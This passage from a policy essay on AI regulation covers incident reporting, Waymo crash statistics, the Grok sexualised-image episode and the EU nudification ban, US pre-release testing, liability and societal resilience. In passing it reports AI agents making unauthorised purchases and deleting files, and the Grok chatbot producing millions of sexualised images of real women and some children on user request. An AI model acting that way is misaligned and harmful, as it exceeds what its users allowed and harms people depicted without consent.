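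Flying has become far safer since then, but it's hard to say how much of the improvement came from reporting, because better engines, cockpit warning systems and training arrived over the same decades. The number of reports doesn't settle this either, as it also depends on how willing people are to report. The evidence for the reporting system is therefore mainly a long list of hazards that were reported and fixed, which is weaker than the evidence from Gujarat.

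The case for copying aviation's incident reporting is still fairly strong, because other AI developers could learn from warnings like those OpenAI had before the Hugging Face intrusion. But pilots have a personal reason to report problems, because their own safety depends on the plane. Engineers at AI companies face much less physical danger, and a detailed report might help a competitor as well as a regulator.

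### Counting driverless-car crashes

Driverless cars are unusual among AI systems because outsiders can count their crashes. Since 2021, the US road-safety regulator has required companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles. Waymo, the largest operator of driverless taxis in the country, also publishes how far its cars travel. Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, reports the company's own analysis of more than 270 million miles up to June 2026. In that analysis, Waymo's cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, and 95% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death.

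An outside study, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), also found fewer crashes, though it had less data. It examined crashes from mid-2021 to 2024 for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 64 crashes that a reasonable person might have reported to the police. That was 68% fewer per mile than human drivers had in the same areas, with a 95% confidence interval of 60% to 75%. The rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, partly because about half of the Waymo cars that crashed had nobody inside.

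The researchers needed more than the crash reports to produce these figures. The 1,692 reports covered only 977 separate incidents, because companies sent updates and more than one company often had to report the same crash. The researchers read the descriptions, nearly all of which had some text blacked out, and judged which incidents were comparable with crashes that people report. They could calculate a rate only for Waymo, because the law doesn't require companies to report mileage and no other company published enough mileage data.

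Incident reports about general-purpose models also leave out how many tasks a developer's agents completed. Ten incidents in a year would be alarming in a thousand tasks but reassuring in a billion. Neither Article 55 nor SB 53 expressly requires developers to disclose the number of tasks.

Even with mileage data, some comparisons with human drivers remain uncertain. Waymo had no fatal crashes in the IIHS study, but human drivers would have had only about one over the same distance, so the absence of any could easily be luck. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) puts Waymo's crash rate 76% below that of human drivers in Phoenix, 35% below in San Francisco and 4% above in Austin, where there was little data. Bryan Reimer of MIT told Sataua that Waymo's software and cars keep changing, so its older miles may be a poor guide to how safe its current cars are. This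 problem is worse for general-purpose models, since a leading model may be out of date within months.

The IIHS study also excluded freeways, because Waymo's driverless cars didn't use them at the time. On 5 November 2026, three of the cars entered an active construction closure on a freeway near San Francisco. In a separate incident, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says nobody was hurt and there were no collisions. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways, and Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in its other markets.

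This was the department's second attempt to deal with the problem. After similar incidents in the spring, Waymo restricted freeway driving and recalled 3,871 vehicles to update their software, according to eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall*. Waymo gradually resumed freeway rides from late July. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, reports that the department acted because of "recurring incursions" into construction zones despite the corrections. Before anyone was injured, the department learned that the correction had failed, partly because a car in a closed lane is easy to see.

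The department removed Waymo's permission for one kind of road without needing to decide whether Waymo was safer than human drivers overall. Waymo can regain that permission by showing that its cars respond safely to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. By contrast, SB 53 mostly requires developers to report to the same state only after harm has occurred.

### How general-purpose models compare

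The more successful examples share several conditions, though none meets all of them perfectly.

| | Measurable outcome | Known causes | Independent check | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic chemicals, 14 US states | Pounds released | Mostly | Limited | None for missing a goal the factory set itself, under the basic model |
| Factories in Gujarat | Pollution against a legal limit | Mostly | Random repeat readings | Closure, or loss of power and water |
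| Waymo | Crashes per mile | Often | Outside researchers, using Waymo's mileage | Loss of permission to drive |
| General-purpose models | Test results, but no agreed count of harms | Sometimes | Varies, and developers often choose the evaluator | Fines, and in the EU withdrawal from the market |

A handful of cases can't establish which conditions are essential. The American factories improved even though the planning rules set no limit on releases, and compliance with New York's hiring law was low even though the law had a countable outcome. The comparison is more useful for identifying which AI risks most resemble those that procedural duties have reduced.

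Common kinds of misbehaviour by AI agents, such as unauthorised purchases and file deletions, are good candidates for measurement. They happen often enough to count, and developers can often find out which permission or missing safeguard allowed them. OpenAI already counted serious flags when it replayed its employees' tasks with GPT-6 Astra. A regulator could ask every developer for a similar rate, have someone else repeat a sample of the tests, and check whether the rate falls from one model to the next.

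*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) argues that testing a model in isolation is inadequate for harms that depend on the product. A hiring tool's selection rates or a medical assistant's errors would be more meaningful measures for a regulator, provided businesses had to collect them.

Precedents from other industries are least useful for rare disasters. Regulators can't wait for attacks with biological weapons to happen before judging whether a duty works, so they have to rely on substitutes such as test scores and near misses. These may be good substitutes, but a lower score doesn't establish that the risk has fallen by the same amount. A factory's pollution is the harm itself, or very close to it, whereas a model's answers to virology questions are several steps away from an epidemic.

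Independent checks should be easier to repeat on models than at factories. Pollution changes from day to day, so two honest readings can differ, while a second evaluator can run the same test many times on an identical copy of a model. Repeating a random fifth of a developer's tests, as the agency in Gujarat did with pollution readings, would be technically simple for anyone with access to the model. Such checks would work only if the developer could not predict which tests the evaluator would repeat and could not replace an evaluator who found something wrong.

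The threat of a penalty also has to be credible. Factories in Gujarat had seen the regulator act against the worst polluters, and it was the worst polluters that cleaned up. The AI Office's power to seek fines is still new, so developers have had little chance to learn what would lead to one. If the Office uses its powers only in extreme cases, the most reckless developers may improve while somewhat careless ones do not.

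## Bans, release limits, liability and resilience as additions

Governments and critics who find procedural duties insufficient mostly propose adding bans on particular outcomes, limits on release, liability for damage, and stronger defences across society. Others would keep the duties light because they expect stricter rules to slow useful work or protect the largest companies from competition. The EU's newest ban came after a single chatbot produced millions of sexualised images of real people.

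### The Grok case

Grok is the chatbot of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which also owned the social network X. In late December 2025, X users began asking Grok's public account to alter photographs of real women and children, often by removing their clothes, and the account posted the results publicly. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that the account posted more than 4.4 million images between 31 December and 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the previous nine days.

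Three groups estimated how many of the images were sexualised. Conger and colleagues did so for *The New York Times*. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit, based its estimate on a random sample, and The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports the counts. The third estimate, from 5 January, is in AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026).

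| Analysis | Images examined | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The New York Times* | 525,000 | Sexualised images of women | At least 41%, or 1.8 million in total |
| CCDH | 20,000 | Sexualised images of anyone, including people in underwear or swimwear | 65%, or 3 million in total |
| AI Forensics | More than 20,000 | People in minimal clothing | 53% |

All three used AI models to classify images, and the *Times* reporters checked a selection by hand. Sampling error is small in samples this large, so the gap between 1.8 and 3 million comes mainly from differences in what each group counted. The figure for children is less certain. CCDH found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample and estimated a total of more than 23,000. With sampling error alone, the true number could be between about 19,000 and 28,000, and using a model to estimate age adds further error.

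On 3 January, *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) quoted a post from Grok's account admitting "lapses in safeguards". Five days later, X limited the account's image tool to paying users. At the average rate in the *Times* estimate, about a million more sexualised images of women would have appeared in those five days. The following week, X said it would block requests for images of real people in revealing clothing. But Conger and colleagues found that Grok still produced images of women in leotards, and that users of its separate app and website could still make sexual content in private.

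xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter of the Code of Practice, according to the Commission's list of signatories, and not the chapters on transparency and copyright. It therefore had to show in its own way that it met those two sets of duties. The safety chapter directs every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Developers have to identify other systemic risks themselves, including threats to fundamental rights, and sexualised images of real people belong in that second group.

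This use was predictable. "Nudifier" apps, which turn an ordinary portrait into a realistic nude, had been spreading for years. The case therefore only weakly supports the argument from breadth of use, but it much more strongly supports a simpler criticism, that a developer can know about a danger and release the product anyway.

Regulators responded within weeks. They mostly used other laws, because the AI Office couldn't yet enforce the duties on general-purpose models. Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States had begun investigations by 22 January. Paul Weiss lists formal investigations by the European Commission, Ireland's data-protection authority, and the British regulators for data protection and communications. The Commission used the Digital Services Act, which already required large platforms to assess and reduce systemic risks. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break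 Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, asks whether Europe needs more AI regulation or only to enforce the rules it has. Eleven months after the images appeared, she still describes the Commission's investigation as a test of whether it can enforce them.

### What the EU has prohibited

The Commission's November 2025 proposal to amend the AI Act contained no ban on nudification apps. The member states and the European Parliament each added one in March 2026 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). Parliament made the ban a red line in the negotiations because of Grok, according to The Next Web's *Brussels strikes deal to thin out AI Act and outlaw nudification apps*.

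The text is in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), and it has applied since 2 December. It covers AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent. A company may not put such a system on the market in either of two cases:

- generating this material is the system's intended purpose;
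- the material is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result of the system's design, and the company lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to prevent it and to correct misuse that people observe or report.

A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system for the purpose of making such material. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, more than twice the maximum for breaching the duties on general-purpose models.

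The first case is a plain ban. The second, the one that matters for a general-purpose chatbot, depends largely on procedure. An official must establish what the company could have foreseen, whether the result is reproducible, what safeguards were in place and how the company responded to complaints. Safeguards count as adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. The regulation sets no threshold for a sufficient reduction. A filter that stopped 99% of the images in the *Times* estimate would still have let 18,000 through in nine days.

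The regulation also makes this evidence easier to collect. Testing whether a model will produce child sexual abuse material could itself be a crime, but the preamble recognises such testing as legitimate where national law provides a defence.

Much of what Grok produced would probably fall outside the ban. The preamble excludes realistic images of partly nude people if no intimate parts are visible, whereas CCDH's count included people in swimwear. Nobody has published the share of Grok's images that would meet the legal definition. The restriction that X announced in January covered bikinis, so it was broader in this respect than the law that followed. Legislators had a reason to keep the ban narrow, since a wider one could have caught fitting-room apps for clothes shops. But many women who complained about Grok's images would still have to rely on other laws.

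Open-weight models are harder to cover. According to Köver (2026), in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*, someone who removes the safeguards from an open model becomes responsible for the altered version as a new system. That is fair to the original developer, but authorities then have to find whoever altered the model.

On the ban's first day, nine of the ten leading nudifier sites were still online, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). The ten had drawn more than 38 million visits in October, over 6 million from the EU. The German think tank Agora Digitale Transformation did the research for Green members of the European Parliament, who want stronger enforcement. One day is too short to judge a law, but the companies had known the date since July. The only site that appeared to have gone was governed by Estonian law, which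 suggests the ban will work best on companies that an EU authority can reach.

National authorities enforce the ban against most systems, but they are not equally ready. The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) reports a complaint by 81 members of the European Parliament that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper enforcement framework. The AI Office enforces the ban against Grok, because xAI built both the chatbot and its underlying model and because the chatbot is part of a very large platform. The Commission is also trying to cut off access to nudification sites. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* describes requests for information to Google, Apple and Meta about what their app stores, search engine and social networks do to keep such tools away from users.

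Outsiders could count Grok's public images but can't count what people generate in a private app, and platforms can obstruct research even on public material. Marsh, in *Sexualized images on X*, says that X blocked the campaign group AlgorithmWatch's work on this kind of material. An authority enforcing the ban will therefore need companies' logs and test results as well as complaints from victims.

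### Whether a ban has to wait for the harm

A legislature can't ban an outcome until somebody names it, but the outcome needn't have happened yet. A legislature could, without waiting for an attack, ban the release of models that give novices expert help with biological weapons. It would then need a test for "expert help", and would face the same arguments about thresholds and refusals that OpenAI faced with GPT-6 Astra.

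The ban on nudifier apps came late for other reasons. The harm to victims was well known before November 2025, when the Commission left it out of its proposal, but the ban came only after Grok had made it a public scandal. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) quotes Michael McNamara, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators, as saying that victims had previously been "left to seek a remedy" and that the EU was now stopping the abuse at source. The ban came eleven months too late for the people in Grok's images, but it will stop such abuse at source for future victims if authorities enforce it.

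Bans therefore suit harms that officials can describe precisely and that come from capabilities with few legitimate uses. They would do much less about a model that gives bad medical advice or ranks job applicants unfairly, because nobody can ban all medical advice or all rankings. A legislature could still set a limit within one use, such as a minimum selection ratio for hiring tools.

### Limits on release

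A developer can usually launch a model despite a bad test result, as OpenAI did with Astra, because nobody outside the company has a right to delay the launch. The AI Office can restrict or withdraw a model already on the market, but a release limit would apply before the public or an attacker had used the model.

The United States has moved in this direction without passing a law. An executive order of June 2026 called for a "voluntary framework" that gives the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order says it creates no licensing requirement. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls, which normally restrict what companies supply to foreigners, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic could offer them again from 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

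Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) argues that this amounts in practice to licensing, where a company needs permission before it may sell something. If a company knows the government can take its model off the market within days, it has a strong reason to hand the model over in advance and wait for approval, whatever the arrangement is called. Anthropic's case made that threat credible. A defender could reply that the government intervened against one company for 19 days, while a licensing system would stop every developer by default.

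Thirty days could be long enough for government testers to learn something useful. It is ten times as long as Apollo Research had for Astra, but less than half as long as METR spent on a single question at Anthropic, so the testers would still have to choose what to leave out.

The main objection is that outsiders can't see how the process works. The Information reported in November 2026 that the administration was refusing to release information about it (*Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*). Without published criteria, a developer can't know which result would delay its model, and the public can't tell whether officials stopped a dangerous release, missed one or favoured one company over another. Officials have good reason to keep some test questions secret, since a developer could train its model on them and an attacker could learn from the answers.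 That doesn't justify withholding the criteria or the number of models they have delayed.

Secrecy also makes the benefits impossible to measure. The 19-day withdrawal clearly hurt Anthropic and its customers, who lost the use of two models, but it may have prevented a serious attack or nothing at all. When Anthropic itself restricted Mythos Preview in April, software companies had time to repair flaws. That is a plausible example of what a delay can achieve, but Anthropic chose that delay and explained it.

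Such limits also don't cover research models that are never meant for release, like the main one in the Hugging Face intrusion, or open-weight models that people have already downloaded. Release decisions also depend on evaluations. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues expect that, before allowing a model's deployment, many governments will want confidence that its developer has tested it properly. Without good tests, a government would have to either approve nearly every model or block models on suspicion.

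### Liability

Bans and release limits require officials to act before or during a harm, while liability applies afterwards. An injured person asks a court to decide whether the company took reasonable care, or whether its product was defective. The court can apply either test to a use that legislators didn't anticipate when they passed the law.

Liability also gives a company a reason to look for dangers itself. Suppose a safeguard costs $5 million and would remove a 10% chance of causing $100 million of harm. The safeguard is worth $10 million to society, so the company should buy it. If victims could always prove their case, the company would expect to save $10 million in damages and would buy the safeguard. If they could prove it only a quarter of the time, the expected saving would fall to $2.5 million and the company would do better to take the risk.

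Lawsuits against Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, show how difficult proof can be. Families sued the company over the deaths of underage users. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed most of one case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, to proceed, including claims that the app was a defective product. The plaintiff did not need a rule on companion chatbots to bring the case. In January 2026, the company and its co-defendant, Google, agreed to settle that case and several others, so no jury decided whether the chatbot had caused the death.

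A jury would have found that hard to decide. A death of this kind usually has several causes, and a family has to show that the product was one of them and that it contributed enough. Statistics alone may not prove this. Suppose that 2 in 10,000 teenagers with similar difficulties would come to serious harm in a year without a certain product, and that 3 in 10,000 do with it. Among a million such users, the product would be responsible for 100 of the 300 cases. The chance that it caused any particular case would be one in three, but civil courts normally require a cause to be more likely than not. With statistics alone, all 300 families would lose, although the company had harmed 100 of them. The product would have to more than double the risk for statistics to be enough to win a case.

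Conversation logs can provide evidence that the statistics lack, because they record what a particular person read and wrote. Liability therefore depends on monitoring and record-keeping. Test results and safety frameworks also help, since they can show what the company knew. If an open-weight model ran on somebody's own computer, there may be no logs. In a case like the hiring assistant, the developer, the software firm and the employer could each blame the others.

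The EU has tried to ease the problem of proof. Its revised Product Liability Directive of 2024 treats software as a product and is due to apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Courts will be able to order a company to disclose evidence. They will be able to presume that a product was defective if the company refuses, or if the product did not meet a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage. They will also be able to presume a defect or a causal link that is likely but excessively difficult to prove for technical reasons. Victims could therefore make more use of the documents that other laws require. The directive covers death, injury, and damage to property or data, but not discrimination, so it would not help an applicant rejected by a biased model.

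A family that wins a lawsuit can collect damages only if the defendant can pay them. Character.AI announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, as Futurism reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. Whether or not the lawsuits caused the bankruptcy, it matters to anyone with a claim, because people who are still owed money usually have to share what is left with other creditors. In early December, the company announced a winning bid of over $32 million for its platform, subject to court approval. A business of that size has little more financial reason to avoid causing $10 billion of harm than to avoid causing $100 million.

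A law could require developers to carry insurance, as many countries require of drivers. To set premiums, insurers would probably ask for evaluations, incident records and an outside audit. But no insurer could cover the full loss from the largest disasters, and compensation could not undo any deaths.

### Strengthening society's defences

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. Their position lies between expecting superintelligence to remake society and defending the status quo. They think AI is transformative and will keep improving quickly, but argue that its effects will arrive only as fast as people and organisations change. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. They therefore urge governments to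 reform institutions as well as models.

Resilience offers protection that none of the other additions can. A hospital that has patched its software is safer from every attacker, including one who uses an open-weight model, a resold account or no AI at all. The evidence for this is fairly good in cybersecurity, where the NCSC found that good practice would have prevented nearly all the AI-assisted attacks it had seen.

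However, resilience makes potential victims pay for protection against somebody else's product, which can seem unfair. A developer can fix a hosted model once, while thousands of organisations have to repair their own systems, and the poorest are usually the slowest. If 95% of 10,000 hospitals installed an urgent update within a week, 500 would still be vulnerable.

Victims can't prevent some harms themselves. A woman whose photograph is online can't stop a stranger from putting it into a nudifier, and resilience measures can only help her afterwards, through quick removal of the resulting image, support and police who take her complaint seriously. This is one reason a ban suits this harm better than resilience measures.

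If Kapoor and colleagues are right about the pace of change, institutions have some time to prepare, though attackers may adapt faster than hospitals do. Defenders can use that time only if they know when models gain a dangerous capability. They learn this mainly from capability tests, incident reports and monitoring, so preparing society makes it more valuable to require them.

### The case for keeping the rules light

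Opponents of stricter rules make two main arguments. The first is that waiting for approval delays a model's benefits, such as helping a doctor find a diagnosis or a company repair its software, and the people who would have benefited rarely know what they missed. The second is that rules can be wrong, and a disclosure law is easier to correct than a licensing agency once it has staff and procedures and companies have adapted to it.

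The EU's experience gives this some support. In the preamble to its amending regulation, the EU concedes that compliance had become a heavier burden than expected, largely because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. A strict rule can be expensive without protecting anyone if companies don't know how to follow it.

The other argument is that compliance costs can weaken competition, because much of the cost is the same whatever a company's size. A $2 million yearly audit would take 20% of the revenue of a firm that earns $10 million, but 0.02% of the revenue of one that earns $10 billion. AlgorithmWatch wants stronger action against sexualised images, but it warns against making open-source developers liable for every conceivable misuse by others. Köver reports that it fears this would paralyse independent research and leave the market to the few large companies that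 already dominate it.

This argument is strongest against broad liability and rules that apply to every developer. It is weaker against duties that cover only the most advanced models, because few small firms can afford to train them. Neither side appears to have good figures on how many useful products stricter rules would prevent.

Relief for small companies also has a drawback, because small companies can do serious damage. Under the AI Act, the maximum fine for a small or medium-sized business is the lower of the fixed sum and the percentage of turnover, and Cuatrecasas notes that the amended Act extends this to somewhat larger firms. A nudifier site with €2 million in yearly turnover would risk at most €140,000, rather than €35 million. Its owners would probably worry more about an order to leave the market, though an authority would have to find them to enforce it.
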